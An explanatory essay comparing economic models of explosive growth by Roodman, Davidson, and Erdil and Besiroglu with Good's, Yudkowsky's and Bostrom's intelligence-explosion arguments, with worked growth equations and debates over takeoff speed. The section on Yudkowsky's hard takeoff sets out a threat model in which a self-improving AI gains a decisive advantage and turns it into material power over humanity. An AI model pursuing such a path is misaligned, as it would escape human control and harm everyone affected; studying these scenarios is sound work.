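# Economic models of explosive growth and AI takeoff as formalizations of the intelligence-explosion argument

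## What did Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom claim about an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines improve machine intelligence, and each improvement speeds up the next. Writers on the subject call the transition from AI of limited ability to AI far beyond human ability "takeoff". The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, developed it at much greater length in 2013, as did the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. All three argued mostly in words rather than equations.

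Between 2020 and 2023, David Roodman and Tom Davidson built mathematical models of accelerating economic growth and AI takeoff. Both were then on the staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded work on risks from advanced AI among many other causes and is now called Coefficient Giving. Whether their models formalize the older arguments of Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom or reach different conclusions depends on what those arguments claimed and how much mathematics they already contained.

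### A machine that designs machines

The argument goes back to Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later authors usually date to 1965. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs and was among the first advocates of Bayesian statistics. He opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he gave the explosion itself a single paragraph. Laid out in steps, it runs:

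1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. It would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

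Those who quote Good often leave out his condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Most of the rest of the paper is about how one might build such a machine, and covers meaning, information retrieval and cell assemblies (groups of neurons that work together).

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Step 3 yields one better generation of machines, and perhaps another after it, but Good did not say how large each gain would be or how long it would take. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next 5, and each later one half as much as the one before, improvement continues forever but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each generation takes thirty years to build, machines would eventually surpass people, but few would call that an explosion.

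The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied a premise that fills part of this gap, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that, within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky (2013) quoted it as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The thesis rules out the shrinking series but doesn't specify how quickly the increases occur. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had already made a weaker claim than Good, writing only of a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI, where Good had written "unquestionably".

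### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers most of the possibilities. Let y be whatever is growing: the output of the world economy, the speed of computers, a score for intelligence. Its growth rate g is the proportional increase per year. Suppose that

g = s · y^B

where s is a constant that sets the pace and B measures the feedback from the size of y to its own growth rate.

If B is zero, y grows exponentially at a constant rate. At 3% a year, it doubles every 23 years. If B is below zero, y still increases without limit, but growth slows as y rises, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant ratio, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years.

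The date at which y becomes infinite follows from the equation for its yearly increase, dy/dt = s · y^(1+B). Integrating from today's value y0 gives y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − B·s·t. The right-hand side falls steadily to zero at t = 1/(B·g0), where g0 is today's growth rate, and y is then infinite. With B = 0.5 and growth of 3% today, that is about 67 years from now. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. After 60 years, y has grown a hundredfold and its growth rate has reached 30% a year. All the remaining doublings happen in the last six or seven years.

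The philosopher Toby Ord describes the same family of curves by the exponent on y in the equation for the yearly increase. Here that exponent is 1+B. An exponent of one gives exponential growth, and anything higher gives a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote. Exponents between zero and one give curves that grow faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, such as quadratic growth. Mathematicians call the point at the asymptote a singularity, and futurists took the word from them. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the computed date is best read as a date by which the equation must have stopped being true, because some limit it leaves out has taken hold.

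### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's central question was how much each generation gains, which Good had left open. He called this "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further cognitive ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to get more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms. He used k, a symbol borrowed from reactor physics, for the return on each unit reinvested, and sketched three cases.

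If k is below one, the process dies out. Someone who expects this can point out that most search problems require exponentially more computation for each linear gain in performance. An AI that spends effort w on improving itself then gets back log(w), and reinvesting that yields log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the first round returns 6.908, the second returns 6.915, and the third exceeds the second by less than 0.00001. Even a machine as clever as John von Neumann would change little in such a world, and millions of copies would not change much more.

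With k slightly above one, growth speeds up smoothly. Yudkowsky attributed this picture, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, the world economy has grown more or less exponentially for many decades, no single AI matters much compared with seven billion people, and machines take over cognitive work gradually as they get cheaper. Even so, Hanson predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

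Good's explosion follows only if k is well above one. The reason to expect such a high value is that an AI could do the equivalent of enlarging a brain, speeding up its neurons and rewriting the algorithms they run. People have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to do any of this to their own brains.

Yudkowsky did not think a single precedent could settle which of the cases was right. In chess, exponentially more computing power buys roughly linear gains in playing strength, which looks like a fizzle. Yet the program Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power that Deep Blue had needed for about 2,700, so better algorithms had produced a gain that would otherwise have taken far more computing power. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but it is doubtful whether the world changed more between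 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He argued that these records describe different processes and that a good theory should be compatible with all of them. For chess, that would mean explaining progress by the available computing power and the accumulated hours of human engineering, rather than just plotting it against time.

His most mathematical passage concerns Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. He supposed that human researchers, thinking at a constant speed, double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves run on computers, the next doubling still takes 18 months, but the one after it takes nine, then four and a half, and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky also gave a continuous version, the differential equation y′ = e^y, where y is the time the researchers experience. Computing speed then follows a hyperbola,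 and B equals one in the general equation because the growth rate of computing speed is proportional to computing speed. This version reaches infinity sooner, after about 26 months, because the researchers benefit from each small gain immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

One of the supposedly informal arguments therefore included an equation for hyperbolic growth, and Yudkowsky pointed to an earlier model by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He kept the qualitative claim that chips would improve much faster than Moore's law once the researchers ran on chips, but he did not offer the equation as a forecast. Rising difficulty could cancel the speedup, but it would have to start rising more steeply exactly when AIs began doing the research, and he saw no reason to expect that coincidence.

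His own position, which he called hard takeoff, asks for more than the Moore's law argument does. It has four premises:

1. An AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its human inventors did.
2. It can make large gains with computing power that it already has or can quickly obtain, without waiting for new chip factories.
3. It can keep reinvesting those gains until it has a huge advantage over humans in solving problems.
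4. It can turn that advantage into material power, for instance by designing proteins that build molecular machinery.

Yudkowsky concluded that an AI could go from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence in years, months, days or even seconds, after which its preferences would largely determine what happened to everyone else. Where in that range the transition would fall depends mostly on premise 2. If the important gains need new factories, one round of reinvestment takes years whatever the value of k. He based premise 1 partly on evolution, since there is no sign that each further improvement in the brains of human ancestors took longer than the last. He admitted that this is hard to quantify.

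Yudkowsky also insisted that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from an economic speedup. As early as 1998, Hanson had published formal growth models in which computers running emulations of human brains substitute for skilled workers and the economy doubles in months. Those models contain no agent smarter than the smartest human, and none that invents a still smarter one. Yudkowsky quoted a 2010 survey in which Anders Sandberg found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He therefore proposed formalizing the return curves, so that each side would have to state which assumptions past observations had already ruled out.

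This proposal reflected a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson over method. Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases with little regard for the details of the present one. His cases were the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought in a faster mode of growth. Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical regularity can break down when the behavior underneath it changes. He argued that human brains had stayed essentially the same while people recorded the growth curves, and that AI would end that. He added that everyone who took the outside view seemed to choose a different set of precedents. But he conceded that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave a lot of room for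 error.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom came closer to a general model. In chapter 4 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so that high recalcitrance means a small gain for a given effort. Bostrom called the expression merely qualitative until someone specified how to measure its terms. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, reconstructs the argument in ten steps, including assumptions that Bostrom seems to need without stating them. In shortened form:

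1. When AI reaches human level, its recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady.
2. Optimization power will rise at that point, because success attracts researchers and money.
3. Growth will therefore carry the system, within minutes to years, to what Bostrom called the crossover, beyond which the system itself does most of the work of improving it.
4. After the crossover, optimization power climbs with the system's own ability.
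5. Recalcitrance does not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
6. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Bostrom relied on three sources of easy gains for the first step. The first is hardware, since a project whose program ran on a single PC could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. The second is content. He imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. The third is algorithms, where a single missing insight might be all that holds a system back. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers would have used up cheap hardware and ready-made text long before their system reached human level. Events have supported the objection about text, because developers trained large language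 models on vast amounts of web text from the outset, leaving little for a later leap.

The third step is the most disputed. Growing interest in a technology does not normally make one project large enough to supply most of its own inputs. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If its engineers spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches and the company makes searching 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to matter. The guide also looks at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 but measures of technical progress show surprisingly little response. This is only one case, chosen for convenience, and energy hardware may be a poor analogy for software, but it is evidence against assuming that a surge of funding will reliably cause a sudden acceleration in progress.

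Growth after the crossover depends on how recalcitrance changes, and Bostrom's equation fits the general growth equation. If the system supplies nearly all the effort, optimization power is proportional to its intelligence I, and the growth rate of I is a constant divided by recalcitrance. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, as Bostrom noted, and he thought the doubling time might be as short as seconds. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic, and if recalcitrance rises, growth slows down. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a later exposition that loosely follows Bostrom, makes this dependence explicit by writing recalcitrance as R(I), the work needed to gain one more unit of intelligence at each level.

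An explosion in Bostrom's sense therefore does not require hyperbolic growth, since an exponential that doubles every few seconds would be enough. Hyperbolic growth can also be too slow to produce an explosion on his timescale. The example with 3% growth takes most of a lifetime to reach its singularity.

### Fast takeoff and sudden takeoff

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long machine intelligence would take to go from human level to strong superintelligence. He defined human level as the intellectual ability of an ordinary adult with the information sources and technical aids available in a developed country in 2014, and strong superintelligence as a level vastly above the combined intellectual capacity of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The duration mattered to him because it affects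 how people could respond. Over decades, they could negotiate treaties and train new experts. In a few months, governments could apply the systems they already have but could hardly build new ones, and in a few hours everything would depend on preparations made beforehand.

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, though he acknowledged that history offers no precedent for a faster one. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries.

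Cotton-Barratt and Ord define takeoff speed differently from Bostrom. They measure the time from near-human AI either to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas or to a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. An eight-month takeoff would therefore be fast by their definition and a five-year takeoff slow, but both would be moderate by Bostrom's.

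The length of a takeoff does not determine whether capability jumps. A sudden takeoff includes a jump, so weaker systems give little warning of the strong one. A continuous takeoff has no large jump but can still be over within a few years or less. For example, the hyperbola described above is continuous at every point before its singularity, however steep it becomes. A slow takeoff can also include a jump. One discovery could lift machines from well below human level to human level overnight, and decades of hard work could follow before they got much further.

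The older texts often don't distinguish the two ideas. In an earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom made a claim about speed when he wrote that the emergence of superintelligence "may be sudden", meaning that the transition might take days rather than years.

*Superintelligence* contains arguments of both kinds. Bostrom wrote that if one key insight eludes programmers for a long time while they solve everything else, the final breakthrough might make an AI jump from below human level to far above it without passing through the levels between. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* replied that such late insights seem rare on a large scale, and that one could tell the same story about any technology.

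Another of his examples is a machine with two parts, a set of specialized techniques and a general reasoner, whose performance depends on whichever part is better. While the general reasoner is the weaker part, its progress doesn't show in the machine's performance. Once it overtakes the specialized techniques, the whole machine improves at the reasoner's pace. The rate of improvement changes sharply at that point, but performance does not jump, and anyone who tested the general reasoner separately would have seen the change coming.

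Bostrom also took from Yudkowsky the idea that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. An AI improving at a steady rate could cross that gap in a month and seem to have jumped suddenly. The surprise would then come from how people measure intelligence, and better measurement would remove some of it. Yudkowsky said he was very uncertain what signs of competence an AI would show on its way to superintelligence, and he set that question aside to study the growth curve.

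## Does the long-run growth of the world economy point to an explosion?

In 2020, David Roodman fitted a version of the hyperbolic equation to 12,000 years of gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists commonly expect GWP growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, because population growth is slowing and income per person in the richest countries has long grown at a steady pace. Roodman wanted to see what a much longer record would imply. He described the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and gave the mathematics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), a technical paper he posted on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

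### Earlier models of population and output

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues were the first to fit a hyperbola to human history, using 2,000 years of population figures. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation in 1993. In the simplest version of his model, output is Y = A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is below one because the amount of land is fixed. Following Malthus, population grows until output per person falls to subsistence level. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the same income, and population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If every person is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology grows at a rate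 c·P, where c is a constant. Population then grows at the rate c·P/(1−α), which is proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth with the feedback exponent B equal to one. Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer obtained a B of 1.22 in one specification and 1.03 in another.

Robin Hanson, whose growth modes Yudkowsky disputed, instead treated world product over two million years as a sum of exponential modes, each with its own constant growth rate (Hanson 2000). A fast-growing mode that starts out tiny has no visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the slower ones and determines how fast the whole economy grows. Four modes fit the data with an average error below 2%, less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Taken literally, the equation implies that the beginnings of industry were already present among the apelike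 ancestors of humans. Hanson also extrapolated from the intervals between past modes and suggested that output in the next one would double in a matter of days.

### Fitting the curve

Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, for a world product of $1.6 billion. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The early population figures come from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most of the income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For the many early dates without an income estimate, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. He knew this could produce errors, such as a slight fall in average income after the Black Death, when incomes in Europe probably rose.

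If world product had grown at a constant rate over the whole series, it would have grown about 0.09% a year and doubled about every 775 years. The most recent doubling took 19 years. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth makes a straight line, but world product stays nearly flat for millennia and then turns sharply upward. Roodman therefore made the horizontal axis logarithmic too, measuring the years left until 2047. A hyperbola becomes a straight line on these axes because output follows a power law in the time remaining. The data lie close to the line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as small deviations from it. The straightness is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because 2047 itself came from fitting the model.

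History also contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects persist. A plague in one century leaves fewer people to make discoveries in the next. An ordinary regression misses this, because it treats each error as a separate disturbance added to a smooth curve. Roodman instead put the randomness into the growth process:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term inside the parentheses is the hyperbolic feedback, and the second allows for depreciation, where δ is negative. The final term adds a random shock at every instant. W is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose variance grows in proportion to time, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

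The square root is there for mathematical convenience. With that form, the substitution X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that financial economists already knew how to solve. An explosion in Y corresponds to X hitting zero. The solution gives an exact probability distribution for output at any later date, but the model assumes how the size of the shocks varies with the size of the economy instead of estimating it from the data. Roodman acknowledged that this could distort the estimate of how random history has been.

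He estimated s, B, δ and σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the whole sequence of recorded output most probable. The solution gives the probability of each level of output given the level before it. He gave older figures less weight, down to about a third of the weight of modern ones. In simulated histories with a known B, this method's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the kind of regression Kremer had used.

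The fitted B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy becomes about 3.5 times as large.

### An explosion in 2047

Starting from world product in 2019, the fitted equation gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. It puts the probability of no explosion at about 1 in 10^69, but this accounts only for random shocks within the equation and leaves out the vastly greater chance that the equation is wrong.

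Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to his model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. The randomness did make the timing of past takeoffs look accidental. Among 20 simulated histories that began in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not exploded by 5000 CE.

Errors in the ancient data make little difference to the date. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by nearly two-thirds, and later ones by progressively less, B fell to 0.49 and the median moved to 2050. Raising them by the same factors gave 0.62 and 2043. Extending the data back a million years caused a bigger problem, because one fit has a median of 2060 but also gives humanity's ancestors a 98% chance of never taking off. Either people have been very lucky or the model leaves out a good deal, and Roodman was certain that it does.

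To check the fit, he looked at where each observation fell in the model's predicted range of outcomes. If the model were right, the observations would be scattered evenly across that range, in no particular order. In the most demanding version of the test, he predicted each point after fitting the equation only to earlier data. World product in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of the predictions based on data through 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them included the earlier acceleration. The values since 1990 all fell low in their predicted ranges. The industrial revolution was thus more abrupt than the equation predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

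The recent shortfall in growth greatly affects the predicted date. Leaving random shocks aside, the formula 1/(B·g0) puts the explosion 28 years after 2019 only if the economy was already growing by about 6.5% a year. World product grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, and at that rate the formula gives a date in the late 2060s. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median explosion date was 2031, so adding 19 more years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. With an alternative series by the economist Brad DeLong, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022.

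### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman did not think output would become infinite, but he didn't want to dismiss the equation as curve-fitting, because it is closely related to the growth model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s and that economists still teach. In Solow's model, capital grows when people reinvest output. Long-run growth is steady because Solow assumed that technology and the labor force grow at steady rates set outside the model.

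Roodman let every input depend on output. He illustrated the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds four units of each input in the next generation instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

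A system like this has no stable resting point, so it tends either to explode or to decay. It can remain unstable even if ideas become harder to find. Suppose the technology gained from each unit of research spending is proportional to A^φ, where A is the level of technology. If φ is negative, research becomes less productive as technology advances. With Roodman's illustrative values for the other parameters, the system is unstable as long as φ is above −9. He calculated a φ of about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015, a period in which research productivity fell steeply.

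Roodman attributed the infinity to three things that the model leaves out. Inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite growth but still allows enormous growth. People would change how much they save and what they invest in. Production also uses up energy and natural resources.

He tested the third in a simulation that begins with abundant resources, which replenish themselves by 0.1% a year while economic activity depletes them. At first the replenishment speeds up growth and brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then the booming economy consumes resources far faster than they can recover, and output falls to almost nothing. Roodman chose the rate of depletion himself and let nobody in the simulation respond to the shortage, so the collapse isn't a forecast, but it shows that the same feedback can end in ruin as well as in infinite wealth. He concluded that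 the human economy is inherently unstable and that a wide range of futures is credible, including a spike, a crash or a combination of the two.

### Garfinkel's objections

A few months later, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged the historical evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He examined the claim that growth rates had risen in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century, and found "very little empirical support" for it. He had written most of the article before Roodman's work appeared, and his main target was Kremer.

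Garfinkel's first complaint was about the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological datasets, which he considered better grounded, were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Roodman agreed that the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might yield no more insight than verbal argument. But he pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. His own regression on population before 1700 put B between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both exponential growth and hyperbolic growth only slightly weaker than Roodman's estimate.

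Garfinkel worried that nobody knows the shape of the curve before about 1500, and that the modern data produce the acceleration on their own. Roodman's check on errors in the ancient data doesn't settle this, because he raised or lowered all the early figures together, which leaves a long acceleration in place.

Garfinkel also suggested that the growth rate might instead have jumped once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution, when energy sources, institutions and research all changed. Roodman had compared his hyperbola with constant exponential growth rather than with a single jump, and almost any model that allows for acceleration will fit the data better than constant exponential growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the hyperbola in a comment on Garfinkel's article. He conceded that the estimates for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use,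 but argued that continuous acceleration with random shocks is simpler than a series of separate exponentials and more closely fits the data since 1500, which are more reliable.

Roodman was more willing to concede points. He said that growth may well accelerate in episodes, as his own results for the 19th century suggest, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. But he didn't think this made the future much safer to predict. Hanson's model is built from such episodes and still implies another, far faster one. Garfinkel agreed that two past jumps make a third fairly likely, though less likely than the hyperbola would suggest. He and Roodman ended up disagreeing less about the future than about the past. *A note on historical economic growth*, a later post on the blog Cold Takes, called the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth,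 which seems about right.

The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer, is a problem for the model even if the ancient data are accurate. Kremer's feedback depends on extra output leading to extra people, but for more than a century rising incomes have accompanied falling birth rates. Roodman responded by modeling output instead of population, because a richer society can spend more on research even if it has fewer children. In his model with several inputs, advancing technology shifts investment away from the number of people and toward their education. When he fitted his equation to population alone, the median explosion date moved to 2175.

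This answer is only partly convincing, because the version with several inputs still assumes that population grows when output does. If population growth is instead set outside the model, and everything else stays as Roodman had it, instability requires φ to be above about −1.6 rather than −9. His estimate for the modern United States, −3, is then in the stable range. An economy whose population no longer responds to output could therefore settle into steady growth, which is roughly what the richest countries have experienced.

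### A feedback loop without machines

Roodman's model has the same kind of feedback as Good's argument. Output funds the people, capital and technology that produce more output, much as Good's machines design better machines. Unlike Good, Roodman also estimated how strong the feedback has been, with a margin of error.

Roodman's model does not include machine intelligence. Its single variable is the value of what the world produces, and its parameters were estimated from centuries in which people had all the ideas. Roodman did name AI as the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, but he based that on the progress of computers and AI research, not on the model. His median explosion date of 2047 is therefore not an estimate of when machines will match human abilities. The model also cannot show whether machines that do people's work would restore the link between output and population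 that the demographic transition broke.

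## Could AI make economic growth accelerate again?

In 2021, Open Philanthropy was estimating when AI might transform the world, to help decide how to divide its money among causes. In a draft forecast, Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, had defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product grow by 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. She gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, those odds had to be far too high.

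Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looked for economic reasons to rule out explosive growth and didn't find any. He defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, a rate at which the world economy doubles in under three years. His task was easier than forecasting, since he only had to show that economics does not rule out such growth.

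### The ideas feedback loop

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. But over the past 10,000 years, growth in gross world product has accelerated enormously. Davidson explained both facts with the feedback loop that Kremer and others had modeled: more ideas lead to more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas.

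The loop is powerful because many people can use the same idea at once, as the economist Paul Romer emphasized in 1990. Each factory needs its own machines, but one better design can raise output in all of them. This is why growth tends to accelerate in models like Roodman's, where reinvesting output increases population, capital and technology all together.

Some of the evidence comes from Kremer, who compared five regions that had no contact with one another for about 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population at the start of that period. The match would occur by chance only once in 120 times, but the evidence is weak because there were only five regions and they differed in much besides population.

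The shift to smaller families broke the loop around 1880, and from then on extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Growth in the leading economies soon stopped accelerating.

A rival explanation is that ideas became much harder to find. Davidson tested this by varying φ, which sets how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. His values ranged from 0.5, estimated from 10,000 years of history, to −2, estimated from 20th-century US data. In most of the models he examined, growth accelerated across this range if extra output produced extra people, and stayed steady if population growth didn't depend on output. He concluded that smaller families mattered more than ideas becoming harder to find, though he thought it reasonable to remain uncertain.

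AI could restore the feedback loop between ideas and output. Davidson imagined Google announcing robots that can do anything a human worker can do, at lower cost. People could then use output to build more robots, and some of those robots would do research, producing ideas that raise output further. The loop would no longer depend on how many children people have.

### When growth explodes

A small model shows how much automation this takes. Suppose that output is

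Y = R^γ · K^a

where K is capital and R is the stock of research, meaning all the research effort accumulated so far. The exponent a is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and γ is the same thing for research. Labor is fixed, so it doesn't appear. People put a constant fraction of output into capital and another constant fraction into research, and nothing wears out.

Because both stocks grow out of the same output, the ratio between them settles down to a constant. Output is then proportional to K^(a+γ), and so is the yearly addition to capital. Dividing by K gives capital's growth rate:

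g = c · K^(a+γ−1)

where c is a constant. This is the general growth equation again, with a feedback exponent B of a + γ − 1. If a + γ is below one, growth slows as the economy gets bigger. If it is above one, growth is hyperbolic.

For example, if a = 0.4 and γ = 0.3, the sum is 0.7, and each doubling of capital lowers the growth rate by about 19%. If machines then take over many tasks from people, raising a to 0.8, the sum is 1.1, and each doubling of capital raises the growth rate by about 7%. This change comes entirely from automation, as research is no easier than before.

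These values are not far from the estimates. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review supported by Open Philanthropy, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derived a condition of the same form and put γ at about 0.32, based on American research productivity. The exponent on capital then has to exceed 0.68. In an appendix to his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson used a version in which research needs labor as well as capital, and growth explodes if capital's share of income rises above 75% in both research and the production of goods. The share was about 40%, and he thought it unlikely to reach the threshold within two decades on current trends, but possible by the end of the century.

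Crossing the threshold does not guarantee fast growth. If capital is growing by 3% a year when *a* reaches 0.8, it becomes infinite in the model only after 333 years. Even if *a* equals 1, this takes 111 years. Davidson expected explosive growth within a few decades of crossing such a threshold, but in this simple model that happens only if automation also gives growth a large direct boost.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's second model, growth can accelerate even if technology does not improve, because people can use output to build AI workers. They estimated that in 2023 it cost about $15,000 in hardware and electricity to match the computing power of one human brain. If an AI worker at that price produced as much as an average American, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. They assumed software as efficient as the brain and left out the cost of robot bodies.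 If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though hardware has been getting cheaper.

### Explosion or stagnation

The same model shows why Davidson took stagnation seriously. With labor fixed, growth stays constant only if a + γ equals exactly one, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Many models of long-run growth have this problem, and Solow criticized one of them for relying on such unlikely luck.

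Semi-endogenous growth models avoid the problem by attributing steady growth to a rising number of researchers, who make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson gave this explanation of growth since 1900 about a 75% probability. But the United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, and the share of workers who do research cannot rise forever, so income growth should slow as well. One projection with such a model put income growth at an average of 0.45% a year through 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth. Davidson thought a gradual slowdown was the most likely outcome without major progress in AI.

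He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". In the main text he put the probability above 10%, reasoning that sufficiently advanced AI had more than a 30% chance of arriving in time and more than a one-in-three chance of causing explosive growth if it did. Elsewhere in the report he put the overall probability at about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu mistakenly described the 30% as conditional on advanced AI. They thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were "about even".

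Most economists would probably have given much lower figures. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year through 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. They had seen growth figures only for the 20th century and had not been asked about advanced AI or explosive growth, so we can learn little from their answers about what they would expect if machines could replace workers. Davidson listed the reasons for their confidence as a question for further research.

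Economic data also showed little sign of an approaching explosion. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed seven tests for one, using variables such as wages, productivity and capital's share of income. In American data up to about 2014, five of the tests pointed away from explosive growth. The other two pointed toward it, but the trends were so slow that it would not arrive until around 2100. This made Davidson more doubtful about explosive growth before 2040, but hardly changed his view of the second half of the century.

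He was less convinced by the argument that 30% annual growth is too far above any rate on record. Growth in world output had risen from about 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and then to 3%, and each new rate would have looked impossible beforehand. This history is a good reason not to rule out 30% on precedent alone, but it doesn't make another tenfold rise likely.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

The most serious objection came from economists who had modeled automation themselves. In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them essential. In Davidson's illustration, machines make bread and cheese almost instantly, but a person still has to assemble each sandwich, so sandwiches are made only as fast as that person works.

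Something similar has happened to farming, which once made up a large share of the economy. Its productivity has risen enormously, but people want only so much food, so food prices fell and farming became too small a part of the economy for further gains to raise overall growth much. In the 2017 model, if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays steady. That could explain why a century of automation has not made growth accelerate. If some essential tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

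Davidson accepted the logic but didn't think it ruled out an explosion. Machines might take over half the remaining tasks in one year, two-thirds of what is left in the next, and three-quarters in the year after. Growth could then keep accelerating even though some work always remained for people. Growth could also be explosive before the bottleneck slowed it. If people insist on human carers, for instance, care will eventually absorb most spending, but output of everything else could grow very fast before then.

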